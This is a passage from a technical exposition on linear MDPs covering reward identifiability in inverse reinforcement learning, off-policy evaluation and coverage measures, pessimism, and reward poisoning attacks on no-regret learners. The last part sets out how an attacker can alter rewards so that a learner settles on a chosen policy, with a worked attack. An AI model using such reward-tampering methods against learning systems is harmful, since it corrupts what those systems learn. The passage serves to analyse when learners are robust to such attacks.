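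Cao and colleagues state their main theorem for endless episodes with discounting, where the formula is the same except for a factor γ in front of the last term. They also note that n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards. The policy's probabilities sum to one in each state, so it supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves n unknowns, one for the value of each state.

Two rewards that fit the same expert differ by a function of the form

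ψ_h(s) − E[ψ_{h+1}(s′) | s,a], with ψ_{H+1} = 0.

Adding such a function to the reward is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, and their expected sum over an episode is ψ_1(s_1) whatever the agent does. Returns are more informative about such changes, because a change that leaves every return the same must cancel on each trajectory, not just on average.

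In the two-step example, a denotes the action that π takes in each state and b denotes the other action. A softmax expert with λ = 0.2 and the original rewards takes a at x with probability 0.88, b at u with probability 0.88, and b at v with probability 0.82. Multiplying the log-odds by λ gives differences in Q-value of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. These equal the differences in reward, because both actions at x lead to the same distribution over next states and nothing follows step 2. An observer who did not know λ could identify only the ratios of these differences.

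This expert takes every action with positive probability, so its trajectories cover the whole reachable span, whereas a deterministic policy can leave parts of it uncovered. The obstacle here is that the learner doesn't see the rewards, and even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves their values undetermined. Recording the expert's rewards would make every reachable direction identifiable.

The two obstacles can occur together when data are finite. With λ = 0.02, the expert would take the worse action at u about once in 500 million visits, so no realistic data set would show how much worse that action is.

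### How linear features limit shaping

Potential shaping can assign an arbitrary number to every state, but the resulting reward may not be linear in the features. In a linear MDP, E[ψ_{h+1}(s′) | s,a] is automatically linear in φ(s,a). The shaped reward is therefore linear exactly when ψ_h is, which means that some vector z_h satisfies

φ(s,a)·z_h = ψ_h(s) for every action a in every reachable state s.

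The vector z_h must give all actions in a state the same value. Equivalently, it must be orthogonal to every feature difference φ(s,a) − φ(s,b). The corresponding change in the reward parameter is z_h − M_h z_{h+1}, the same formula that turns value weights into rewards. This change does not depend on the policy used to build M_h, because z_{h+1} gives all actions in a state the same value.

At step 2 of the example, the feature differences between actions are (1, 0, −1) at u and (½, −½, 0) at v. They span two dimensions, and the only direction orthogonal to both is (1, 1, 1), which adds the same constant to every reward. At step 1, the single difference (½, ½, −1) determines one of the two reachable dimensions, and the other is again a constant added to every reward. The softmax expert's actions therefore determine three dimensions of the reward in total and leave one constant per step undetermined.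 If each state-action pair had a separate reward, shaping would also allow u and v to have different constants.

For step 2, this gives θ_2 = (p, p + 0.6, p + 0.4) for some p between 0 and 0.4. The true value of p is 0.2. An observer can therefore learn the differences between all three coordinates from the expert's actions, without seeing any rewards, and this is enough to find the best action in both u and v. The rewards that π collects determine the first two coordinates exactly but not the third.

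Setting the function v to zero in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward λ log π_h(a|s), which would explain the policy if the expert cared only about the current step. In the example, this reward is −0.43 for action a at state u, −0.04 for b at state v and −0.34 for a at state v. Linearity rules it out, because the features of a at state v are halfway between those of the other two pairs, so a linear reward would have to be −0.23 there. To restore linearity, the value of state v must exceed that of state u by 0.21, which is the true gap between the expert's values at the two states. The features therefore reveal a difference in value that the policy alone does not.

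In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) show that, as a general rule for finite processes, the set of rewards that are linear in given features and fit the expert is the intersection of the set of all rewards that fit the expert with the range of the feature matrix. They point out that this intersection may contain only one reward if constant rewards are outside that range. In a linear MDP, constant rewards are always in the range, so the reward can be determined at best up to an added constant at each step.

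Shehab and colleagues also assume that the reward does not change over time. This adds a lot of information because the expert looks less far ahead near the end of the episode, and the change in its behaviour helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. In a 5-by-5 grid world with 15 steps, where each move succeeds with probability 0.9, they find that the expert's policy determines all rewards up to one constant, even without features.

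The result fails if the agent cannot stay in the same cell. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the agent's choices do not affect when it stands on a black square. Adding any fixed amount to the reward of all black squares therefore does not change the expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues use the same argument to show that the reward in a periodic process is not identifiable up to a constant.

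Rewards that stay the same over time can conflict with the data, unlike time-dependent rewards. Shehab and colleagues give a linear-algebra test for whether any such reward explains a given policy. Suppose an analyst assumed θ_1 = θ_2 in the example. The expert's choices at u and v would then imply that b is better than a at x by 0.1, but the expert prefers a by 0.4. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the returns of π, because π never takes an action whose features have a nonzero third coordinate.

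### Curvature and the unidentifiable directions

For linear rewards, a single matrix determines the unidentifiable parameter directions. Let J*(Θ) be the highest expected reward plus entropy bonus that any policy achieves under the parameters Θ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that two parameter vectors give the same expert trajectories exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of J*. This kernel is the same for every Θ, although the Hessian varies.

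The proof rests on a formula for the curvature of J* in a direction ξ:

ξᵀ∇²J*(Θ)ξ = (1/λ) Σ_h E[A_h(s_h,a_h)²].

If we treat ξ as a reward parameter, A_h(s,a) is the Q-value of action a under the expert's policy minus the average Q-value of the actions the expert takes in s. The curvature is zero when no action has an advantage over another at any state the expert reaches. This happens only for potential shaping or for changes to rewards that no policy can reach.

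In the example, let Δ_x, Δ_u and Δ_v be the amounts by which ξ changes the reward gap between a and b in each state. With λ = 0.2, the curvature is about

0.52 Δ_x² + 0.26 Δ_u² + 0.37 Δ_v².

The Hessian has rank three. Its kernel contains the two constants and the direction (1, −1, 0) at step 1, which affects no reward.

This Hessian plays the same role as the feature covariance in a regression on observed rewards, so directions with small positive eigenvalues take more trajectories to estimate accurately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse an estimator that minimises J*(Θ) minus the inner product of Θ with the expert's average feature vectors. They prove that its squared error, weighted by the Hessian, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n expert trajectories. For deterministic transitions and an expert who fits the model, no estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

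Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem assumes that the kernel is trivial. This assumption always fails in a linear MDP with a separate parameter for each step, because the kernel contains the constants, but they note that the analysis extends to the parameter space with the kernel divided out.

### Experts who always choose the best action

As λ shrinks to zero, the expert stops taking inferior actions, so its choices no longer show how much worse those actions are. An optimal expert in the example takes a at x, b at u and b at v. These choices imply three inequalities, one for each state, in which the action taken has at least as high a reward as the other. Many parameter vectors satisfy all three strictly, and they still do after any sufficiently small change. The inequalities therefore rule out some parameter vectors but do not determine any dimension of the parameter. A reward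 of zero everywhere also satisfies them. Cao and colleagues trace this observation to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when one can recover a quadratic cost from optimal control.

One response is to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this does not work well in linear MDPs. The simplest proof is in their later paper, *Reward Compatibility* (2025). Take a one-step process with S states, two actions and one feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, θ also cannot be above 0, so it must be 0. The learner has to check every state to rule this out, and so needs at least S observations of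 the expert, even though the reward has only one parameter.

Linearity restricts the rewards and transitions but not how the expert breaks ties. An expert with θ = 0 is indifferent between actions, so its choice may vary arbitrarily from state to state. A softmax expert with θ = 0 would choose each action half the time in every state, so a few states would be enough to recognise it.

The 2024 paper also says that the feasible set contains only the zero reward if no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other available actions at any step. Taken literally, this condition is not sufficient. Suppose the expert's action has feature 0.2 in one state and 0.9 in another, while the alternatives have 0.1 and 0.8. No threshold separates 0.2 and 0.9 from 0.1 and 0.8, yet the expert is optimal for θ = 1. Whether an action is optimal depends only on how it compares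 with others in the same state, so the condition should concern feature differences between actions in the same state, as in the analysis of shaping.

To avoid the dependence on S, Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how badly a reward fits. They define the noncompatibility of a reward r with an expert π^E as

J*(r) − J(π^E; r),

where J*(r) is the best expected return under r, without an entropy bonus, and J(π^E; r) is the expert's. It is zero exactly on the feasible set. For a linear reward, J(π^E; r) depends on the expert only through its average feature vectors, so the learner doesn't need to know what the expert does in every state. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates noncompatibility to within ε from a number of expert episodes of order H³d/ε² and a number of exploration episodes of order H⁵d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on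 S.

Their example is an expert who can choose a muffin, a cake or a soup and takes the muffin. The true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, respectively. A candidate reward of 0.99, 1 and −1 has a noncompatibility of only 0.01, although the feasible set excludes it. A candidate that gives −1 to both muffin and cake and 1 to soup has a noncompatibility of 2. But a candidate that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup also scores 0.01, although it reverses the expert's preference between cake and soup. Demonstrations cannot show this error because the expert never takes either.

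## What do one policy's data say about the value of other policies?

A clinic with records of one treatment rule may want to know how well another rule would work before trying it. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. The learner again sees every state, action and reward along trajectories of π, and wants the expected return of a different policy π′. Estimating that return doesn't always require knowing the whole reward parameter.

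### The condition on mean features

Suppose first that the learner knows the transitions. It can then compute the average feature vector of π′ at each step h. Call this vector Ψ_h. The value of π′ is

J(π′) = Σ_h Ψ_h·θ_h.

If nothing restricts the reward parameters, the data determine the value of π′ if and only if every Ψ_h lies in the visited span U_h. Both directions follow from the lemma of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. If Ψ_h lies in U_h, then Ψ_h·θ_h = Ψ_h·θ_h^∥, and the data determine θ_h^∥. If some Ψ_h lies outside U_h, let v be its component orthogonal to U_h. For any number c, replacing θ_h by θ_h + cv changes no observation but adds c‖v‖² to the value of π′, so the data are consistent with any value.

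In the two-step example, let π′ copy π except at v, where it takes the other action. Its average features are (½, ½, 0) at step 1 and ½(1, 0, 0) + ½(0, 1, 0) = (½, ½, 0) at step 2. Both vectors lie in the visited spans, so the data determine the value of π′, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The learner therefore knows that this switch would raise the return from 0.85 to 1.0, although π never took the new action. Switching at x instead makes Ψ_1 equal to (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to U_1, so the data do not determine the value.

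The condition concerns the average features of π′, so it can hold even when the features of individual actions lie outside the span. In the earlier three-armed bandit, a learner who had only picked the first arm knew that the other two arms had average rewards of 2 + α and 2 − α, for some unknown α. A policy that picks each of these two arms half the time has average features (0, 2), a multiple of the first arm's features, so its value is 2 whatever α is.

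### Intervals from the limits on rewards

When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a policy value that the data don't determine still lies within an interval. Its ends are the smallest and largest values of Σ_h Ψ_h·θ_h over all parameters that reproduce the observed mean rewards and keep the reward of every state-action pair between 0 and 1. If there are finitely many pairs, solving a linear program gives each end. The table gives the result for all eight deterministic policies in the example.

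| States where π′ switches action | Values that fit the data | True value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| v | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| u | 0.75 to 1.25 | 1.05 |
| u and v | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.2 |
| x | 0.35 to 1.35 | 0.45 |
| x and v | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6 |
| x and u | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.65 |
| x, u and v | 0.4 to 1.9 | 0.8 |

The data can show that a policy improves on π even when they don't determine its value. For example, switching at both u and v yields at least 0.9, which is more than π yields. The data can also determine the difference between two policies' values without determining either value. Switching at both u and v yields exactly 0.15 more than switching at u alone, because the difference between the two policies' average features lies in U_2. The intervals of possible values for these two policies overlap, so comparing the intervals would not show which policy is better.

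### When the transitions are unknown too

A learner who doesn't know the transitions must also estimate the average features. The first, Ψ_1, depends only on π′ and the initial state distribution, which the learner can estimate from the data. The rest follow from Ψ_{h+1} = M′_hᵀ Ψ_h, where M′_h is the continuation matrix of π′.

The data determine the projected matrix Π_h M′_h, although π′ did not generate them. The learner sees the next state s_{h+1} and knows π′, so it can look up the features φ′_{h+1} of the action that π′ would take there. Then

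Σ_h⁺ E[φ_h φ′_{h+1}ᵀ] = Π_h M′_h.

If Ψ_h lies in U_h, this projected matrix is enough to compute Ψ_{h+1}. The learner can therefore work forward from the first step, checking whether each Ψ_h lies in the visited span U_h. As long as Ψ_h passes this check, the learner needs no data from any state s′ that π doesn't reach. The probability that π′ reaches s′ is Ψ_h·μ_h(s′), which is zero because μ_h(s′) is orthogonal to U_h.

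At the first step h where Ψ_h lies outside U_h, changing the hidden component of θ_h still changes the value of π′. The value is therefore identifiable under the same condition whether or not the learner knows the transitions. When that condition fails, not knowing the transitions widens the interval of possible values, as it did for the untried action at x.

### Coverage parameters

With finite data, it also matters how well the data cover the directions that π′ uses. A coverage parameter measures this with one number. The oldest version is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's probability under π′ to its probability in the data. This ratio is infinite for the switch at v, because π never takes the new action.

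Two versions use the features instead:

- pointwise coverage, the average of φᵀΣ_h⁺φ over the pairs that π′ visits
- mean-feature coverage, Ψ_hᵀΣ_h⁺Ψ_h.

For the switch at v, pointwise coverage at step 2 is ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6, while mean-feature coverage is 2. In a linear MDP, mean-feature coverage is always at least 1, and it equals 1 when π′ = π.

If the learner knows the transitions, reward noise is independent across steps and the penalty is negligible, the variance of the estimated value is σ²/n times the sum of the mean-feature coverages over all steps. With σ = 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 episodes for π and 300 for the policy that switches at v. If π's action at v had features (0.9, 0.1, 0), the switching policy's coverage at step 2 would rise from 2 to 82, and estimating its value to the same standard error would require about 8,300 episodes.

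Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, use pointwise coverage to evaluate a changing policy when the features may also depend on the policy. They bound their evaluator's squared error by a term that vanishes with more training, plus terms for sampling and model error that scale with this coverage. The data need not cover directions that the evaluated policy doesn't use. Their algorithm switches to collecting data with the current policy whenever coverage exceeds a chosen limit.

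The guarantee assumes that the features are approximately Bellman complete. Exact completeness means that if the next step's values are linear in the features, then the current reward plus the expected next value is linear too. A linear MDP satisfies this for every policy. Without completeness, the true average features of π′ no longer describe how estimation errors build up.

### Feature-dynamics coverage

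Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, study endless episodes with discounting and assume only that the Q-function of π′ is linear. The data are separate transitions, drawn from any distribution. As in the earlier discounted equation, let Σ = E[φφᵀ] and C = E[φφ′ᵀ], except that φ′ now holds the features of the action that π′ would take in the next state. The value weights satisfy

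(Σ − γC) w = E[φr].

Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) replaces the three averages with sample averages and solves for w. The quantity 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of Σ − γC, is a flawed measure of coverage. Doubling all features divides it by four without changing the problem. It also doesn't depend on where episodes start, although the value of π′ does.

Amortila and colleagues' alternative, feature-dynamics coverage, takes three steps when Σ and Σ − γC are invertible:

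1. Fit the best linear predictor of the next features from the current ones, B = (Σ⁻¹C)ᵀ.
2. Start from φ_0, the average initial features under π′, and apply B repeatedly. If γᵗBᵗ tends to zero, the discounted average of the resulting vectors is m = (1 − γ)(φ_0 + γBφ_0 + γ²B²φ_0 + ⋯).
3. Compute F = mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

Even when the series in step 2 diverges, the formula F = (1 − γ)² φ_0ᵀ(Σ − γC)⁻¹Σ(Σ − γC)⁻ᵀφ_0 still applies. Amortila and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough n, the error in the estimated value is at most of order

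V_max/(1 − γ) · √(F log(1/δ)/n),

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. Here V_max is the largest possible return. The leading term doesn't contain the number of features d, because the learner needs accuracy in only one direction. The smaller terms and the required n can depend on d and 1/σ_min. A second bound uses the sample version of F and has no such extra terms, but it replaces log(1/δ) by d + log(1/δ). It holds for every distribution of initial states at once.

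Earlier coverage parameters are special cases of F. With one-hot features, F is the sum of μ′(s,a)²/μ_D(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where μ′ is the discounted occupancy of π′ and μ_D is the distribution of the data. If the features merge states into groups, F has the same form in the smaller process whose states are the groups. Under Bellman completeness, which holds in every linear MDP, B predicts the expected next features exactly, so m is the true discounted average feature vector of π′ and F is the mean-feature coverage.

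Amortila and colleagues also show that F is at most 1 when the current features in the data, the next features under π′ and the initial features under π′ all have the same average. The features must also include a constant, and γᵗBᵗ must tend to zero. Earlier conditions of this kind compared whole distributions, not just averages.

### When linear estimators fail

F is defined only if Σ − γC is invertible. Linear estimators, including LSTD, fail without this condition. Perdomo and colleagues define linear estimators as those that use the data only through low-order averages such as Σ, C and E[φr].

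The condition can fail in a process with just two states. State s_0 always leads to s_1, which leads back to itself, and γ = ½. The features are 1 at s_0 and 4 at s_1, and the rewards are −r/2 and r for some unknown r. The Q-values are then r/2 and 2r, so the value weight is r/2. If eight ninths of the data come from s_0 and one ninth from s_1, then Σ = 24/9 and C = 48/9, so Σ − γC = 0. The average E[φr] is also zero, whatever r is. LSTD's equation is therefore 0 × w = 0, which every w satisfies, even though averaging the rewards seen at s_1 would give r. Perdomo and colleagues use a more general version of this example to show that other estimators can succeed where linear ones fail.

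The general argument also relies on changing the rewards without changing the averages. If Σ − γC is singular, some nonzero vector v satisfies (Σ − γC)v = 0. Adding φ·v − γE[φ′·v | s,a] to the reward of every state-action pair changes each Q-value by φ·v, but changes E[φr] by (Σ − γC)v, which is zero. In a linear MDP, the added reward would be linear in the features, so regressing rewards on features would reveal it if the data covered all feature directions.

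Fitted Q-iteration needs a stronger condition than LSTD. Each round multiplies the previous error by γΣ⁻¹C, so the powers of this matrix have to shrink. Perdomo and colleagues use the same two states with features 1 and 2, γ = 0.9, and nine tenths of the data from s_0. The multiplier is then about 1.52, so 20 rounds magnify an error by a factor of more than 4,000. LSTD avoids this problem because it solves the equation directly.

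### Why linear Q-functions are not enough for evaluation

If the Q-functions are linear but the MDP is not, an unobserved reward can affect every value even when the data cover all feature directions. Perdomo and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2020 paper by Amortila, Jiang and Xie, again with s_0 leading to s_1. The features are γ at s_0 and 1 at s_1, and the rewards are 0 and r. The Q-values are γr/(1 − γ) and r/(1 − γ), so they are linear in the features for every r. Data from s_0 alone cover the only feature dimension but contain no information about r. In a linear MDP, a reward of 0 at s_0 would imply θ = 0, and hence a reward of 0 at s_1.

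When the process has several steps, the same gap can make the required sample size grow exponentially. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, construct a process with two actions in which every policy has linear Q-functions. The data cover the d feature directions equally, which is the best possible coverage. Each step has D = d/2 ordinary states and one special state, and the data contain only the ordinary ones.

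The first action in the ordinary states has features e_1, …, e_D, which are orthogonal unit vectors, and always leads to the next special state. The special state has features (e_1 + ⋯ + e_D)/√D. If the first action has value q in every ordinary state, then by linearity the special state has value √D·q. The value grows by this factor of √D at every step back from the end of the episode, so a mean reward of r_0 in the ordinary states at the last step becomes a value of r_0 D^{H/2} for an episode that starts in the special state.

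The data contain no reward before the last step, where each reward is 1 or −1 with mean r_0. The value is 0 if r_0 is 0 and 1 if r_0 is D^{−H/2}, and telling these two cases apart takes on the order of D^H samples. With 20 features and 10 steps, r_0 is either 0 or 0.00001, and the learner needs on the order of 10 billion samples.

The process cannot be a linear MDP. The first action leads from every ordinary state to the next special state, so e_c·μ_h would have to equal 1 at that special state for each c. The probability of moving there from the current special state would then be √D, which is above 1 when D is at least 2.

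Wang, Foster and Kakade prove a similar exponential bound for data collected by one fixed policy, assuming linear Q-functions only for the policy to be evaluated, π′. The collecting policy's own value is always easy to estimate. They also show that exponential error can be avoided if the data distribution is close to the one π′ induces, or if the features are Bellman complete for π′.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that learning from fixed data can require a number of samples that grows with the number of states. This holds even with three steps, a known class containing the true value function, and a bounded ratio between policy and data probabilities. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) that a learner who chooses its own actions may need exponentially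 many samples, even if the optimal Q-function is linear and the best action is better than all others by a fixed amount.

Complete trajectories make the problem easier when the Q-functions of all policies are linear. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári showed that, with good coverage of all policies, a reasonable number of trajectories is enough to find a good policy, but they left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Zheng gave an efficient algorithm with the 1/ε² sample size mentioned earlier and proved that the exponent 2 is necessary.

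Zheng's algorithm runs one regression per step, from the last step to the first. To build a regression target, it adds up the recorded rewards until it reaches a state where the predicted values of the best and worst actions differ by at least twice the error margin. It then replaces the remaining rewards with the best predicted value minus the margin. This value lies between the true lowest and highest action values, so some random choice between two actions has exactly that value. The expected target is therefore the Q-value of an actual policy, and such Q-values are linear by assumption. The result doesn't contradict the 2020 lower bound, because the data in that lower bound never contain the special states and so violate Zheng's coverage condition.

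### Pessimism

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit. For instance, suppose one arm has a mean reward of 1 and 10,000 observations, while 100 other arms have a mean of 0 and one observation each. With standard normal noise, the highest of those 100 observations averages about 2.5, so the learner almost certainly chooses an arm with a mean of 0.

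Pessimism means ranking policies by a lower limit on their value, so that a policy ranks highly only if the data support it. In the bandit, one could subtract four standard errors from each arm's average. The good arm would then score about 0.96, and the other arms would almost certainly score lower.

In a linear MDP, PEVI (the pessimistic value iteration mentioned earlier) subtracts β times the confidence width from each estimated Q-value. With high probability, the subtraction is at least as large as the estimation error, so overestimated actions can't mislead the learner. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the loss against the optimal policy π* is then at most

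2β Σ_h E_{π*}[√(φ_hᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ_h)],

where β is of order dH up to logarithmic factors. Only coverage of the optimal policy matters. If the data cover it well, the loss after K episodes is of order d^{3/2}H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than factors of d and H. The result doesn't require data from a fixed policy, since the experimenter may choose actions adaptively.

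In the two-step example, the optimal policy switches at u and v and has a value of 1.2. A pessimistic learner with unlimited data from π would switch only at v, because that policy has the highest lower limit in the table, 1.0. That policy improves on π by 0.15 and falls short of the optimum by 0.2. PEVI's bound doesn't shrink to zero here either, because the optimal policy takes the other action at u, and the confidence width for that action never falls. A learner that chose the policy with the highest upper limit would switch everywhere and get a true value of 0.8, which is worse than π.

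PEVI can be more cautious than the data require, because it penalises each action separately. In the earlier three-armed bandit, the widths of the second and third arms stay large, so with a large enough β PEVI would keep picking the first arm, which has an average reward of 1. A learner that computed lower limits for whole policies would choose between the other two arms at random, which guarantees an average reward of 2.

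## When can tampered rewards make a chosen policy look best?

So far, every learner has seen genuine rewards. In a reward poisoning attack, an attacker watches a learner explore and changes some of its rewards to make it settle on a policy the attacker has chosen, called the target policy, π†. The supplier of a training simulator could do this, for example. The attacker cannot change the states, actions or transitions, and incurs a penalty of |r̂ − r| each time the learner receives r̂ instead of r.

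Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process attackable if, for every no-regret learner (one whose average regret per episode tends to zero), some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes as the number of episodes T grows. The attack's total cost must also be sublinear in T, meaning that its average cost per episode tends to zero.

Under these conditions, the attacker must leave the rewards on the target policy's own path almost unchanged. Once the learner follows π† almost all the time, changing one of those rewards by a fixed amount adds to the attacker's total change in a fixed share of episodes. Those rewards determine the visible component of each θ_h, where U_h is now the visited span of π†. The attacker can keep the total small while changing only the hidden component, because that component affects only rewards that the learner receives when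 it deviates from π†.

### The criterion

Theorem 4.2 of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turns this into an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false reward parameters θ_1†, …, θ_H† that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- Q_h†(s,π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q_h†(s,a) for every other action a
- φ(s,π†(s))·θ_h† = φ(s,π†(s))·θ_h
- ‖θ_h†‖ ≤ √d.

Q† is the Q-function of π† under the false parameters, and the first two conditions apply at every state s that π† reaches at step h. The second condition means that θ_h† and θ_h have the same visible component. Since π† is fixed, Q† is linear in the false parameters, so the problem is a convex quadratic program that standard software can solve. By the theorem, the process is attackable exactly when the largest margin, ε*, is positive. Otherwise it is called intrinsically robust.

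A positive margin suggests a simple attack. The attacker leaves rewards unchanged along the path of π† and replaces all others with rewards of mean φ(s,a)·θ_h†. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary linear MDP in which π† is the best policy. Each episode in which the learner deviates from π† adds at least ε* to its expected regret, and the attacker changes rewards only in those episodes. If the learner's expected regret over a million episodes is 2,000 and ε* is 0.2, it deviates in at most 10,000 episodes on average, or 1% of them.

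### Applying it to the two-step example

Let the target be the original policy π, and again write a for its action in each state and b for the other action. At v, a earns 0.5, and the rewards on π's path determine that b earns 0.8. No choice of hidden component changes this gap, so the best margin is ε* = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the process is robust for this target.

To make π look best, an attacker would have to alter rewards on its path. The learner predicts the reward of b at v as twice the reward of a at v minus the reward of a at u. For b to look no better than a at v, the reward of a must be at least as high at u as at v. The attacker could raise the reward at u by 0.3, lower the reward at v by 0.3, or split the change between them. Since π visits each state in half of the episodes, the changes average 0.15 per episode and total 150,000 over a million episodes.

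This protection disappears if b at v has features (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0). Its reward is then the third coordinate of θ_2, which is hidden. The attacker can lower that coordinate to −1.52 before θ_2† reaches the length limit of √3. This makes a better than b by 1.72 at u and by more at v and x. If tampered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the coordinate only to 0, which reduces the margin to 0.2 but still leaves the process attackable.

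The next table uses the original features again and gives the best margin for each of the eight deterministic target policies, with tampered rewards between 0 and 1.

| Target's actions at u and v | Target takes a at x | Target takes b at x |
|---|---|---|
| a at u, a at v | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| a at u, b at v | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b at u, a at v | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| b at u, b at v | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The margins in the third row are small because the attacker has to lower two rewards, and lowering one raises the other. The alternatives at u and v earn the first and second coordinates of θ_2, and the reward of a at v fixes the sum of these coordinates at 1. The best compromise is θ_2† = (0.55, 0.45, 0.6), which leaves each alternative 0.05 below the target's action.

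An attacker can therefore steer the learner to a policy that takes b at x, a at u and b at v, and is worth 0.6, half the optimal 1.2. The worst policy, which takes b at x and a elsewhere, is worth 0.45, and the attacker cannot make the learner choose it.

The attacker may also accept more than one action in a state. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of target policies that all reach the same states. If the attacker wants action a at x and u but doesn't care what happens at v, the program omits the comparison at v and the margin rises from −0.3 to 0.2.

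Robustness here means that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack, though others may not. An attacker could easily fool a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate estimate for each state-action pair, by supplying a reward of 0 whenever the learner tried b at v. Nothing the learner had observed elsewhere would contradict that reward. To resist, a learner must use the linear model to infer the reward of b from the rewards on the path.

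### The one-step case

The criterion comes from linear bandits, where there are no states and the target is a single arm. Wang and colleagues use the same program with one parameter vector and a length limit of 1. In their three-armed example, the attacker wants the learner to pick the first arm. That arm's reward is held at 1, and the attacker can choose only α in the other two rewards, 2 + α and 2 − α. The best choice, α = 0, gives a margin of −1. Dividing all vectors by 10 satisfies the length limits and leaves the margin negative. Without the third arm, the attacker could choose α = −2, which lowers the second arm's reward to 0.

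Linear programming duality implies that, if we ignore the length limit, the attack fails exactly when some random mixture of the other arms has average features that are a multiple of the target's and an average reward at least as high as the target's. Here, the equal mixture of the second and third arms meets both conditions. In a linear MDP, we mix deviations from π† instead of arms, and the resulting changes in average features must lie in the visited span at every step.

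Wang and colleagues conclude that a bandit whose arms have orthonormal features is always attackable, because the attacker can lower the reward of each non-target arm separately. But their proof lets the attacker lower these rewards by an arbitrarily large constant, even though the parameter's length cannot exceed 1. With two such arms and a target reward of −0.9, the attacker can lower the other arm's reward only to about −0.44, which is still higher than the target's. The conclusion holds when the target's reward is nonnegative.

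### Length limits and reward limits

The program limits the length of the false parameters but doesn't require the false rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which can change the answer. For example, in one tabular process, action a at the start leads to u or v with equal probability, while action b always leads to v. The target policy takes a and earns 0 at the start, 0 at u and 1 at v, so a is worth 0.5. Since v is on the target's path, its reward is fixed, and b is worth 1 plus its own immediate reward.

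The length limit allows that reward to be −1, which lets the attacker make b worthless. But if rewards can't be negative, b is worth at least 1 and the attack fails. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), who study attacks on learners in episodic processes, likewise find that changing rewards alone cannot guarantee success when rewards are bounded. Anyone applying the criterion to a system with a fixed reward scale should add the reward limits to the program, which remains convex because the limits are linear.

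### Checking the proof

The argument that a positive margin is enough has a gap. Q† assumes that the learner returns to π† after a deviation, but a deviation can lead to a state that π† never reaches, where the program doesn't require π† to be the best policy.

For example, suppose b at x leads to a new state z, where π's action has features (0, 0, 1) and a second action has features (0, 1, 0). Suppose also that b at v has features (0, 0, 1), so the process is no longer robust for π. The false parameters θ_1† = (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) and θ_2† = (0.2, 0.8, 0) satisfy the program with a margin of 0.2. Under these parameters π earns 0.85, but a learner that takes b at x and then the second action at z earns 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The attacker also needs to lower the reward of b at x to 0, which reduces that total to 0.8. In general, comparing π† with the best continuation after each deviation rules out such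 cases. The program stays convex because the best continuation value is a maximum of linear functions of the parameters.

The other half of the theorem says that no cheap attack works when ε* is zero or negative. To prove it, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a version of LSVI-UCB, the algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to each estimated value, as their example of a learner that resists. They suppose that a cheap attack has succeeded and derive a contradiction when ε* is negative:

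1. The learner follows π† in nearly all episodes, so it visits every state-action pair on the path a number of times proportional to T.
2. The total tampering grows more slowly than T, so the genuine rewards swamp it. Working backward from the last step, the proof shows that the visible component of the learner's value weights approaches the true one.
3. The learner still chooses the target's actions, although their bonuses have almost vanished. Its estimated value for any alternative therefore can't exceed the target's by more than a vanishing amount.
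4. The one-to-one correspondence turns the estimated weights into reward parameters. The proof replaces their visible component with the true one and keeps the hidden component. The new parameters match the true rewards on the path and have a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*.

The difficulty is in the last step, where the new parameters must also satisfy the length limit. The proof is meant to ensure this by keeping the learner's value weights no longer than 1/(2S), where S is the number of states. It sets the ridge penalty in episode t to λ = 4HS√(dt) and cites a lemma of Jin and colleagues. But that lemma bounds the length of the weights by 2H√(dt/λ), so a bound of 1/(2S) requires λ = 16H²S²dt. With the smaller penalty used in the proof, the bound is √(H/S)·(dt)^{1/4}, which grows with t.

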